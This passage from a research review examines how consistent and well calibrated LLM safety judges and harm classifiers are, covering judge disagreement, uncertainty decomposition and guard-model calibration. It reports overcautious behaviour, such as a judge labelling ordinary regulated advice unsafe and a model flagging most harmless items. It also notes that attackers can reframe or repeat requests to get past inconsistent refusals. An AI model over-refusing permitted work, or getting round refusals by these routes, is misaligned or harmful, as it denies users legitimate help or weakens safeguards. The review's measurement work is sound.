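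Judges also differ in what they count as "safe". *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* compared six judges on responses to two groups of queries. The first group contained 300 requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions about people. The second contained 56 queries about violence and other overt harms. The judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on refusal, safety, helpfulness, explanation, warnings and cultural sensitivity. They assessed each response in English and in machine translations into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. For the first group, they also assessed ten rewritten versions of each response.

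The study reports both raw agreement and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Alpha can be low even when verdicts agree almost every time. Across languages, Command A's safety verdicts on the advice responses agreed 98.7% of the time, but alpha was only 0.09. The judge gave nearly all the responses the same label, so chance alone would have produced about 98.5% agreement. A low alpha in such a case doesn't prove that a judge is erratic, because the sample contains too few responses with the other label to show whether the judge can recognise them consistently.

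In English, the six judges agreed fairly well about safety for overt harms (92% agreement, alpha 0.60) but no better than chance for regulated advice (74%, alpha −0.04). Much of the disagreement about advice came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which labelled most of the responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. Haiku applied this stricter standard with moderate consistency (alpha 0.58 across languages and 0.65 across rewritten responses). A clearer policy would probably reduce such disagreement more than extra runs would.

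Individual judges also gave different verdicts in different languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the Hindi version of one response unsafe because it lacked warnings, but labelled the English original safe even though it lacked them too. The overall effect of language is uncertain, since the judges ran at their default temperatures and the study did not thoroughly check the translations by hand. The published agreement figures for French and Farsi are also identical on all six criteria for regulated advice, which looks like a copying error.

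### Inconsistent refusals at Cloudflare

Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes inconsistent refusals during professional use. The internet infrastructure company used Anthropic's Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in more than fifty of its own code repositories. The version it used lacked the additional safeguards of Anthropic's generally available models but still refused some requests.

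Cloudflare reports that a model refused to look for vulnerabilities in a project, then agreed to do the same research on the same code after an unrelated change to the project's environment. In another case, the model found and confirmed several serious memory bugs but refused to write a demonstration exploit, then gave a different answer when the request was framed differently. Cloudflare also reports that an identical request could produce different outcomes in different runs.

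The post gives no counts, so readers can't separate variation within each environment from variation between them. If the model refused the vulnerability research half the time in both environments, a quarter of paired runs would show a refusal in the first and an acceptance in the second. Ten runs in each environment would have been much more informative. A change of answer after reframing is not always an inconsistency, because the new framing can add relevant information, such as that the user has permission to test the code.

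Cloudflare concludes that the model's refusals are not consistent enough to serve as a complete safety boundary. This holds whether the refusals vary because of framing, environment or chance, since an attacker can change the framing or environment, or repeat the request.

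## Telling contested requests from missing knowledge

Suppose a classifier flags each of two requests in half of its runs, whatever the wording or context. In the first, a user asks which objects the academic literature most often records in cases of self-harm. The policy forbids instructions for self-harm, and careful reviewers disagree about whether a list of objects counts as instructions. In the second, a user asks about heating a product in a closed room and gives only its trade name. Anyone familiar with the product would know it is a fumigant that gives off a toxic gas, but the classifier has no reliable information about the name.

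Researchers call uncertainty about contested requests aleatoric, meaning that more knowledge would not remove it, and uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic, meaning that more knowledge would. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) suggests asking for clarification or abstaining when an input is ambiguous, and hedging, using tools or improving the model when knowledge is missing.

Whether a request is contested or a case of missing knowledge depends on what information is available. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives the example of two classes that overlap on one feature but separate once a second is added, which turns aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic. Similarly, most reviewers might agree about the self-harm request if they knew it came from a hospital researcher. A request is therefore contested only relative to a particular policy and set of facts.

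Some studies use "epistemic" and "aleatoric" the other way round. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) calls a gap in a moderation policy epistemic, presumably because the moderation team can fill it, and calls missing evidence, such as an absent transcript, aleatoric. In this report's terms, the policy gap would make a request contested, and the absent transcript would be missing knowledge.

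### Why repeats look the same

Repeated runs can't distinguish the two requests, because they only estimate the verdict probability, which is 50% for both. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise attributes variation between sampling runs to both kinds of uncertainty.

*Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) shows that pairs of human answers can separate contested requests from those a classifier lacks the knowledge to judge. Suppose the classifier gives each of 100 requests a 50% probability of being harmful, and two informed reviewers label every one. If each request splits reviewers evenly, both will answer "harmful" on about 25 requests and "harmless" on about 25, and they will disagree on the other 50. But if anyone with the relevant knowledge would call half the requests harmful and the other half harmless, the two reviewers will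 agree on all 100.

More generally, let *h* be the share of reviewers who would call a given request harmful, and let *q* be the average of *h* over a group of requests that the classifier treats alike. Then

$$P(\text{both answer "harmful"}) = E[h^2] = q^2 + \mathrm{Var}(h)$$

The variance of *h* measures how much requests really differ in ways the classifier has missed. It is 0 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. *Experts Don't Cheat* uses this idea to train a model to predict one expert's answer after seeing another's. If the model is calibrated, seeing the first answer improves its prediction only when it lacks knowledge. One reviewer's verdict on the fumigant request is enough to predict the others, but on an evenly contested request it doesn't help predict the next reviewer's verdict.

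Uncertainty estimates that rely on the model alone tend to fail when questions are ambiguous. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, found that current estimators worked well on unambiguous questions but performed almost randomly on ambiguous ones. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), adding outside information about ambiguity to a model's uncertainty scores improved error prediction on factual questions for every dataset and uncertainty measure tested. However, the method needs training data labelled for ambiguity.

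*From Answers to Interpretations* proposes a method that uses less compute and estimates ambiguity from the plausible interpretations of an input, without generating answers. This should detect requests whose meaning is unclear, but it would probably miss the self-harm request, because its meaning is clear and reviewers disagree only about how the policy applies.

Another option is to ask the model why it is uncertain. Bachar and colleagues gave moderation models four possible answers: no, yes, inconclusive evidence and inconclusive definition. The models chose the last two in fewer than 5% of cases. But when the researchers removed these two answers from a system that predicts moderation errors, it made noticeably worse decisions for some models about which cases to send to people. The answers therefore help predict errors, but this doesn't show that the stated reasons are correct.

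### Labels from many people

Most safety benchmarks give each request a single label. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) instead had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. A language model had written eleven versions of each of 5,692 seed prompts, from benign to clearly harmful, and the researchers favoured intermediate versions when they selected the final set. Raters disagreed most about prompts from just below the middle of the intended harm scale to four-fifths of the way up. The self-harm request above is one of the study's examples of high disagreement.

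The raters followed their own values and had no common policy, so these ratings probably overstate how many prompts are contested in the sense used here. A written rule could settle some of the disagreements. All the raters were based in the United States, and people elsewhere may disagree about different prompts.

To find out whether a request is contested under a policy, an experimenter has to give reviewers both the policy and the relevant facts, because people, like models, can lack knowledge. If crowd workers had never heard of the fumigant, they might split evenly over the request, and an experimenter who relied on their labels would wrongly conclude that it was contested. Expert reviewers are less likely to lack this knowledge, and they can say whether their verdict rests on a fact about the product or on a reading of the policy.

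A few labels per request are not enough to measure how divided reviewers are. If 70% of reviewers would call a request harmful and 30% would not, three randomly chosen reviewers will all give the same label 37% of the time.

### Adding facts and definitions

An experimenter can also add information to the prompt and see whether the verdict probability changes. The table shows the expected results for the two requests.

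| Test | Disputed self-harm request | Unfamiliar trade name |
|---|---|---|
| Run the classifier again | Flag rate stays near 50% | Flag rate stays near 50% |
| Ask reviewers who have the policy and the facts | They disagree | They nearly all agree |
| State what the product is, or give background on self-harm research | Little change | Flag rate moves towards the reviewers' verdict |
| Add a rule on whether lists of objects count as instructions | Flag rate moves towards the rule's verdict | Little change |

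The added statement needs a control, because alarming words can raise the flag rate even if the model ignores their meaning. One control is to tell the classifier that the same product is a harmless descaler, which should lower the flag rate. The experimenter also has to compare the new verdicts with the reviewers' verdicts. If a definition raises the flag rate on a harmless request from 50% to 95%, the classifier has become more consistent but less accurate on that request.

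A small test of hate-speech definitions gave discouraging results. In the Delft bachelor's thesis *Evaluating the Impact of Explicit Hate Speech Definitions*, Santos (2026) ran Llama 3 8B on the 3,728 cases in HateCheck, a test set for hate-speech detection. The model classified each case with no definition, with two articles of Bulgarian law, and with Reddit's first rule. Santos then drew 50 simulated verdicts for each case from the model's token probabilities.

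| Definition | Agreement between simulated repeats | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 0.104 |
| Bulgarian law | 93.4% | 0.158 |
| Reddit rule | 95.2% | 0.156 |

Both definitions made the verdicts slightly less consistent and the probabilities less accurate, as measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the model's probability and the correct label. But the labels stayed the same under every definition, so a model that applied Bulgarian law correctly could look worse simply because the law and HateCheck define hate speech differently.

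The thesis also reports slightly higher entropy with the definitions, but those figures can't be right. If repeats agree 95.8% of the time, the average entropy can be at most about 0.10 in natural-log units, yet the thesis gives 0.591. The function that converts scores into probabilities may have been applied twice by mistake, which would produce values between 0.582 and 0.693.

Even if the entropies were correct, the design could not show whether a definition gives the model missing knowledge or only makes its verdicts more consistent. The simulated repeats come from the same probabilities as the entropy, so both measure the same thing. Santos acknowledges that the method can't isolate epistemic uncertainty. A better test would give the model definitions that match the labels and check whether accuracy improves most on cases that depend on the definition.

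### Where to spend expert labels

Expert labels are expensive, so a developer needs to know which requests would benefit most from them. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) estimates the two kinds of uncertainty separately for each item, using a judge's predictions and any existing labels.

The judge first predicts how a pool of experts would divide. For a harm verdict, it might predict that half would answer "harmful". The method treats this prediction as if it were a number of expert labels, which Lail calls trust. If the trust is 2, the prediction counts as one "harmful" label and one "harmless" label. Real labels are then added to these:

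$$\alpha_k = \lambda\,\hat q_k + c_k, \qquad \log \lambda = \beta_0 + \beta^{\top} z$$

Here *q̂<sub>k</sub>* is the predicted share of experts who choose label *k*, *c<sub>k</sub>* is the number who have already chosen it, and λ is the trust. The regression on the right estimates trust from *z*, a set of features that includes the judge's stated confidence, how much its prediction changes between versions of the prompt, and how similar the item is to others that experts have labelled. Its coefficients β are chosen to make the existing labels most probable. The judge's predictions get more trust on items similar to those where it has predicted experts' labels well.

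The estimated share of experts who would choose label *k* is *m<sub>k</sub>*, which is α<sub>k</sub> divided by the sum of all the α values. Its entropy splits into two parts:

$$H(m) = E[H(p)] + I(y;p)$$

Here *p* is the unknown true split of the expert pool, and *y* is the next expert's label. The first part, the aleatoric component, is the expected disagreement among experts. The second part, the epistemic component, is how much one more label would reveal about the pool. The table shows the calculation for an invented request with a predicted share of 50% and a trust of 2.

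| Expert labels so far | Estimated share "harmful" | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.00 bit | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 4 harmful, 4 harmless | 50% | 1.00 bit | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 8 harmful | 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.41 | 0.06 |

The first two rows have the same total uncertainty, so a developer who ranked requests by it would be as likely to buy more labels for the evenly split request as for the unlabelled one. Ranking by the epistemic component puts the unlabelled request first. Eight labels reduce that component however they are divided, but the total stays at 1 bit only if they split evenly.

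Lail tested the method on 500 simulated three-sided dice with known biases. GPT-5.6-terra read a description of each die and predicted how 100 rolls would divide among the three sides. The descriptions ranged from uninformative to very informative. Up to ten actual rolls then served as labels. A fair die is like a contested request, because even someone who knows everything about it can't predict the next roll.

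Each estimate mainly tracked the quantity it was meant to measure. The epistemic estimate had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the actual error and only 0.08 with the unpredictability of the die. For the aleatoric estimate, these correlations were −0.12 and 0.45. But the regression's inputs included how informative each description was, and a developer would rarely have such a clear indicator of how much information a judge has. Total uncertainty also had a correlation of 0.57 with error, so separating the components improved the ranking only moderately.

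The judge's stated confidence was misleading. It averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information, and 15 when the description was informative enough for the judge to make almost perfect predictions.

The second test used ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Lail gave the method between zero and ten labels for each of 3,113 items, then compared rules for choosing the 10% of items that would get more labels. Error here is the absolute difference between the estimated and actual share of each label, summed over the three labels and all the chosen items. Choosing items by epistemic uncertainty reduced error by 15.0, compared with 8.2 for total uncertainty and 8.3 for random choice.

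A much simpler rule, which chose the items with the fewest labels, removed 14.3 units. The difference of 0.7 from the epistemic rule had a 95% interval of −6.3 to 7.1, so there is no evidence that the model improved on counting labels. The regression gave every item almost the same trust, about five labels, so the ranking depended largely on how many labels each item already had. Lail's planned main comparison used a related score, whose advantage over total uncertainty was inconclusive (4.5 units, with an interval of −2.2 to 9.4).

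The regression could be more useful for harmful requests, where a judge may know common drugs but not obscure trade names. In Lail's simulations, it beat the simple count when trust varied widely between items, but those simulations assumed that the model was correct. Until someone tests it on harmful requests, a developer could start by labelling the requests that have the fewest labels so far.

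### Disagreement and costly decisions

A developer may instead want to find requests on which people disagree, or requests that would be risky to decide automatically. Yadav (2026) found in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* that these goals can require different measures. The study used 142,658 online comments from Civil Comments, a dataset that records the share of human raters who called each comment toxic. Yadav deliberately included more comments with divided ratings than ordinary traffic would contain.

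Yadav tested an anonymised commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, asking it ten yes/no questions about each comment. One was whether the comment was toxic, six were about specific features such as threats, insults and obscenity, and three were about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person.

The first measure of uncertainty, native confidence, depends on how close the main toxicity probability is to 50%. The second, decomposition-spread, is the average entropy of the six answers about specific features. Suppose a model gives a comment a 96% probability of being toxic, but gives the features probabilities of 60%, 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 2%. Its main answer looks almost certain, but the average entropy of the six feature answers is 0.69 bits out of a possible 1.

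Native confidence was no better than chance at identifying the quarter of comments with the most human disagreement (AUROC 0.46). Decomposition-spread did much better, at 0.75. The model often gave a high probability of toxicity to sarcastic comments that divided raters. Repeated runs would not have revealed the disagreement, because the probability for a comment typically varied by only about 0.009 between runs.

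The advantage of decomposition-spread over native confidence depends on the data and the questions. On 435 comments that several systems rated, decomposition-spread scored 0.61 and native confidence scored 0.56. For Perspective, Google's specialised toxicity classifier, native confidence did better (0.75 against 0.68). The three questions about sarcasm, coded language and targets detected disagreement barely better than chance. On 7,599 comments from a hate-speech dataset, the six-feature measure also fell to 0.52. A harm classifier would therefore need its own questions, which the developer would have to check against human disagreement.

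The results reversed when Yadav measured costs instead. Let *h* be the share of raters who call a comment toxic, *C<sub>fn</sub>* the cost of leaving up a toxic comment and *C<sub>fp</sub>* the cost of removing a harmless one. The expected cost is *C<sub>fn</sub>h* for leaving the comment up and *C<sub>fp</sub>*(1 − *h*) for removing it. Sending it to a person has a fixed cost. Removal is cheaper than leaving the comment up when

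$$C_{fp}(1-h) < C_{fn}h, \quad\text{or}\quad h > \frac{C_{fp}}{C_{fn}+C_{fp}}$$

In the main analysis, the penalty was 5 for leaving up a toxic comment, 1 for removing a harmless one and 0.5 for human review. The threshold was therefore 1/6, or 16.7%. The table shows the penalties for different shares.

| Raters who call the comment toxic | Cost of leaving it up | Cost of removing it | Cheapest choice |
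|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.95 | Leave it up |
| 16.7% | 0.83 | 0.83 | Human review |
| 30% | 1.50 | 0.70 | Human review |
| 50% | 2.50 | 0.50 | Removal or human review |
| 90% | 4.50 | 0.10 | Remove it |

Human review saves the most when the share is at the threshold. When raters are evenly divided, review saves nothing, because removing the comment costs the same as reviewing it. A measure that finds the most contested comments will therefore send reviewers many of the wrong ones. Yadav summarised the cost at different levels of automation as an area, where lower is better. Native confidence scored 0.504, decomposition-spread 0.542 and random choice 0.546.

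Native confidence did well partly by coincidence. The model called too many comments toxic, so a stated probability of 50% corresponded to a human share of only about 24%, fairly close to the cost threshold. After Yadav corrected the probabilities to match the human shares, choosing comments near 50% was worse than random (0.554), while choosing those near the threshold again scored 0.504. A developer with calibrated probabilities should therefore choose comments near the cost threshold. When Yadav varied the costs, native confidence won in 12 of 15 combinations, including all those where a missed toxic comment cost at least three times as much as a wrongful removal.

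The two uncertainties in Yadav's title, disagreement and expected cost, both depend on the share of raters who call a comment toxic. Disagreement peaks when that share is 50%, and expected cost peaks when it is at the threshold. Neither shows what the model doesn't know, so the two are not the aleatoric and epistemic kinds of uncertainty. The cost formula also treats an even split among raters as a 50% chance of error, although removing a contested comment may not be an error. Yadav acknowledges this and describes the results as expected policy costs.

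The study's AUROC values may not carry over to requests for dangerous information, which raise different questions from comments that insult people. The product is also unnamed, so other researchers can't repeat the test. Yadav compared the product's accuracy with that of 14 frontier models and found only one, GPT-5.6-sol, significantly better. But that comparison used just 56 comments, too few to show that the product is as accurate as the other 13.

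### Value conflict or annotator error?

Annotators can disagree because some of them made mistakes, which is a serious objection to using their disagreement as evidence that a request is contested. Someone may misread the request, click the wrong button or misunderstand the policy. Yadav concedes that the rater shares can't separate comments that are hard to judge from comments that some raters got wrong.

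Collecting more labels can rule out occasional random errors as the cause of a large split. If each annotator errs 10% of the time, three annotators will disagree on 27% of requests that have a clear answer. With 100 annotators, such a request would get about ten wrong labels, and fewer than one in 1,000 such requests would get more than twenty. A 50–50 split among 100 people therefore needs another explanation, which could still be a shared mistake, for example if half the annotators take a sarcastic remark literally.

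Asking the same people again would show how often individuals contradict themselves. Similarly, Lail points out that one numerical rating per person can't separate differences between people from each person's own variability. Lail's method doesn't need to separate them, because buying more labels removes neither. A policy team does need to, because careful review can correct mistakes but can't resolve conflicts of values.

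Annotators can also explain their labels and reconsider them later. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four annotators to label 500 items from ChaosNLI and explain each label. At least a month later, the same annotators judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own explanation.

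By this standard, 37.6% of the items had at least one error, and about 15% of the distinct labels were wrong. Removing those labels raised Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, from 0.35 to 0.50, but the items still averaged 1.5 valid labels each. When the researchers kept only explanations that most of the other annotators accepted, alpha rose to 0.69. That stricter filter can also remove a reasonable minority view, so the filter itself accounts for some of the rise. Even when annotators rejected their own labels, they may sometimes have been persuaded by the other explanations rather than correcting an earlier mistake.

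These error rates are probably higher than in ordinary data, because ChaosNLI selected items on which people had already disagreed. But Lail's second test used the division among ChaosNLI's annotators as the truth, so some of the disagreement it classed as irreducible was probably error.

If disagreement comes from stable differences in values, a person's earlier ratings should help predict their later ones. In a study by Li and colleagues, GPT-4.1 predicted individuals' ratings with an average error of 20 points out of 100 when it saw their own ratings of other prompts, and 25 points when it saw the group's average ratings. Random slips would not produce this improvement, but a habit of using higher or lower numbers would. Demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included interactions between traits. Much of the variation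 was between prompts, which limited how much these traits could explain.

For harm verdicts, an experimenter could combine these checks by giving reviewers the same policy and facts, asking them to explain their verdicts, and having them reconsider later. If they still disagree and can defend their reasons, collecting more labels will measure the split more precisely but won't resolve it. Whoever is responsible for the policy then has to decide how it applies.

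## Calibration of harm classifiers

A developer who can't have people review every message has to decide which of a classifier's verdicts to trust. The classifier's stated confidence helps if it is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the classifier is right. Of 1,000 verdicts at 90% confidence, about 900 should be right.

### Three confidence signals

Token probability is the probability the model gives to the token for its verdict. If "harmful" has a probability of 0.3, the verdict is "harmless" with 70% confidence. With two labels, this confidence never falls below 50%.

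Verbalised confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes, such as "8 out of 10". The model generates it as text, so it can differ from the token probability.

Agreement is the share of repeats that return the most common verdict. For a one-token verdict, it is only a coarse estimate of the token probability. With five repeats, agreement can be 60%, 80% or 100%, so many requests get the same score.

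All three signals describe a verdict under a single prompt. Classifier A in the opening example would show 100% agreement under each wording, even though its verdict changes between wordings.

### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Suppose a classifier gives 100 verdicts at 95% confidence, and 80 of them are right. The gap is 15 percentage points. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts verdicts into *M* bins by confidence and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin:

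$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here |*B<sub>m</sub>*| is the number of verdicts in bin *m*, *N* is the total, acc is the share that are right and conf is the average confidence. If the classifier also gives 100 verdicts at 60% confidence and 60 are right, the ECE is half of 15, or 7.5 points.

ECE can mislead in two ways. In small bins, gaps between confidence and accuracy can arise by chance. With ten verdicts at a well-calibrated 80%, the average gap is still about 10 points. Overconfidence on some requests can also cancel out underconfidence on others in the same bin. If a bin at 80% confidence holds equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, a classifier that is right on 60% of the harmful ones and 100% of the harmless ones looks perfectly calibrated.

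In the formula for the Brier score, *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of "harmful" and *y<sub>i</sub>* is the label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

In the example with 95% confidence, each right verdict adds 0.05² and each wrong one adds 0.95², so the Brier score, which is the average, is 0.1825. If the classifier reported 80% confidence instead, the score would be 0.16. The difference of 0.0225 is the square of the 15-point gap between confidence and accuracy. The remaining 0.16 arises because the classifier gives the 20 wrong verdicts the same confidence as the right ones. The Brier score therefore penalises poor discrimination as well as poor calibration, while ECE measures only calibration.

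### What "right" means for a contested request

Suppose a classifier labels 100 contested requests "harmful", each with 60% confidence, and 60% of reviewers would call each request harmful. If each benchmark label comes from one randomly chosen reviewer, about 60 of the classifier's verdicts match and it looks well calibrated. If the labels come from the majority of a large panel, all 100 match and the classifier looks underconfident by 40 points. An evaluation should therefore state whether confidence is meant to predict one reviewer's label or the majority's. With many labels per request, an evaluator can instead compare the classifier's probability of "harmful" with the share of reviewers who chose that label.

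Benchmarks often leave out borderline cases. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a comparison of content moderation models, excluded statements with middling human toxicity scores from one dataset, ToxiGen, so its results for that dataset describe calibration on clearer cases.

Wrong labels can also make a good classifier look overconfident. Hu had two judge models relabel 25 items from the Aegis dataset. The judges agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.91) but less well with Aegis's own labels (0.68 and 0.61), which suggests that a few of those labels are wrong or follow a different policy.

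### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a simple correction for overconfidence. The developer collects labelled requests and records the classifier's probability of "harmful", *p*, for each. The next step is to convert each probability to log-odds, divide by a number *T*, and convert back:

$$p_T = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

The developer tries different values of *T* and keeps the one with the lowest negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −log(probability given to the correct label). The developer then uses that *T* for every later verdict.

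For example, a probability of 95% has log-odds of 2.94. Dividing by *T* = 2.12 gives 1.39, which converts back to 80%. The same *T* turns 60% into 55%. Sampling temperature uses the same formula, but here the developer applies it to the recorded probability after the model has given its verdict.

A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero, so scaling leaves it at 50%, and every other probability stays on the same side of 50%. With two labels and a 50% cut-off, scaling therefore changes the confidence but not the verdicts, so it can't reduce the flip rate, the false alarms or the misses. It also leaves the order of requests by confidence unchanged. Verdicts can change with a different cut-off. If a system flags anything above 20%, a request at 10% isn't flagged before scaling, but a *T* of 2.12 raises its probability to 26%, so it is flagged.

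### How each cause distorts calibration

If a classifier's accuracy varies with the wording of the prompt, a confidence correction fitted under one wording can fail under another. Suppose a classifier always reports 95% confidence but is right 90% of the time under one wording and 70% under a second. A temperature fitted under the first wording lowers the confidence to 90%, which is still 20 points too high under the second. A temperature fitted on an equal mixture of the two lowers it to 80%, which matches the average accuracy but is 10 points too low under the first wording and 10 points too high under the second.

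Changing the dataset causes a similar problem. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first version of Llama Guard had an ECE of 28.6 points on prompts from WildGuardMix. A temperature fitted on XSTest lowered this only to 26.0, while one fitted on 100 examples from WildGuardMix's training data lowered it to 19.9.

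A classifier makes confident errors when it lacks a fact and has no sign that the fact is missing. For example, it may mistake an unfamiliar fumigant for a cleaning product and call a dangerous request harmless with 95% confidence. Temperature scaling lowers the confidence of every 95% verdict equally, so it can't single out this error.

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated even if it can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. If 10% of requests are harmful and a classifier gives every request a 10% probability of being harmful, it always answers "harmless" with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, although it never flags a harmful request. On a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the same classifier would still be 90% confident but right only 50% of the time, so it would be overconfident by 40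 percentage points.

### Guard models in 2024

The October 2024 study by Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 datasets. Average ECE ranged from 14.4 to 28.5 points when the guards classified prompts and from 11.4 to 28.0 when they classified responses. Several guards gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. Calibration was worse on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. ECE for classifying these prompts ranged from 34.9 to 69.3 points.

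Overconfidence can't explain all of these figures. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the error rate. SimpleSafetyTests contains only harmful prompts, so Llama Guard's 13% miss rate there is also its error rate, but its reported ECE was 32.6 points. Either it was strongly underconfident on many of the prompts it caught, or the two figures come from different verdicts.

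Liu and colleagues also tested contextual calibration, which measures a guard's probabilities on an input without content, such as a single space, and divides later probabilities by them. Unlike temperature scaling, this can change verdicts. They found it especially effective for prompts, but some of the benefit comes from the choice of benchmarks. WildGuard gave a single space a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction moved its cut-off for "unsafe" from 50% to 0.5%. Such a low cut-off helps on benchmarks that contain only harmful prompts, where flagging everything is correct. WildGuard's ECE fell to almost zero on the two benchmarks of this kind, but rose from 33.8 to 58.7 points on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where most prompts are harmless.

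Liu and colleagues noted that WildGuard was an exception to the benefit of contextual calibration, but it is not the only one. Without the two all-harmful benchmarks, contextual calibration slightly worsens average ECE for Llama Guard 2 (from 20.7 to 22.0 points) and Llama Guard 3 (from 19.2 to 19.9), although it still helps the original Llama Guard.

### Safety-Flag

Safety-Flag combines about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks, split roughly equally between harmful and harmless. The items include prompts, responses, social-media dialogue and descriptions of moral or immoral actions. Hu tested six open-weight chat models and four guard models on the same items, which earlier calibration studies had not done. Each chat model chose option A to flag the content or option B to leave it unflagged. The guard models gave their usual labels, such as "safe" or "unsafe", which Hu converted to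 the same two verdicts.

The table shows results for the chat models. The ECE columns give averages in percentage points on items that Hu did not use to fit the temperature. The last column gives the error rate on the half of the items with the highest token probability.

| Model | False alarms | Misses | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling | Errors, all items | Errors, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
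| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 12.5 | 3.8 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 16.9 | 3.7 | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 19.4 | 5.1 | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 19.8 | 3.5 | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 12.5 | 4.8 | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 36.8 | 11.8 | 46.4% | 33.2% |

Llama flagged most of the harmless items, and OLMo missed most of the harmful ones. Hu calls these error directions stable because they barely changed between random seeds or when Hu removed a benchmark. They changed much more when Hu swapped the letters assigned to the two options. Llama's false alarms on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%. On the descriptions of moral and immoral actions, OLMo's misses fell from 80% to 2%, while its false alarms rose from 3% to 73%. Much of Llama's apparent strictness therefore came from a preference for the letter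 A, and much of OLMo's apparent leniency came from a preference for B.

Hu tested 12 combinations of model and benchmark with the letters swapped, and the direction of error reversed in 4 of them. Rewording the policy reversed it in one and halved Llama's false alarm rate on XSTest, to 49%. Hu reports only error rates for these altered prompts, so their effect on calibration is unknown.

All six chat models were overconfident. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and temperature scaling reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. A developer would probably get a smaller reduction on new data, because Hu fitted and tested each temperature on random halves of the same pool, with the same prompt and the same balance of harmful and harmless items. In real traffic, harmful messages may be rare. If they made up 1% of messages and the error rates stayed the same, Llama's accuracy would fall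 from 54% to 16%, and its fitted temperature would leave it far too confident.

OLMo's ECE is low partly because its errors on harmful and harmless items cancel. Its calibration error was 31.0 points on harmful items and 6.3 on harmless ones. If it was overconfident on harmful items and underconfident on harmless ones, the pooled gap would be about half the difference between the two errors, or 12.4 points, which is close to the 12.7 points Hu reports for all items.

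Calibration is also a poor guide to whether a model is less confident when it is wrong. Qwen2.5-7B had a higher ECE than OLMo before scaling, but the most confident half of its verdicts contained a third as many errors as OLMo's. Hu measures how well confidence separates errors from correct verdicts using the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). To calculate it, an evaluator sorts verdicts from most to least confident, finds the error rate among the first one, two, three and so on, and averages those rates. Lower is better, and confidence that is unrelated to correctness gives an AURC roughly equal to the overall error rate.

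Token probability ranked errors best for all six models. Verbalised confidence ranked them less well but had a lower ECE than unscaled token probability for every model. Agreement between five samples was the weakest signal for five models and about equal to verbalised confidence for OLMo. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AURC was 0.096 with token probability, 0.102 with verbalised confidence and 0.190 with agreement. A developer with access to token probabilities should therefore use them to choose cases for review, and scale them if the probability values themselves matter.

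The four guards had false-alarm rates of 3.8% to 18.7%, compared with an average of 32.9% for the chat models. Without Llama-3.1-8B, the chat models' average would be about 23%. The guards' ECE ranged from 7.6 to 17.8 points, also below the chat models' average of 20.5. The guards' miss rates varied much more. WildGuard missed 10.9% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm. The guard comparison left out the moral-action items, and the training data for WildGuard and Aegis overlap with the benchmarks of the same names.

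These results support two of the 2024 findings. Several guards still had substantial calibration error, and Llama Guard 3 still had a much higher false negative rate (34.5%) than false positive rate (4.8%). Liu and colleagues found almost the same rates on WildGuardMix prompts, 34.9% and 4.4%. Safety-Flag also provides evidence that calibration and the ranking of errors are separate properties, and that temperature scaling improves only calibration.

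### Models that forecast their own refusals

Gondil (2026) tested whether models can predict their own refusals in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* The study used 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, at five harm levels from clearly safe to clearly harmful, each in three wordings. A model first predicted whether it would refuse a request and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a new conversation. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the model's later response, so a model could score perfectly while refusing harmless requests.

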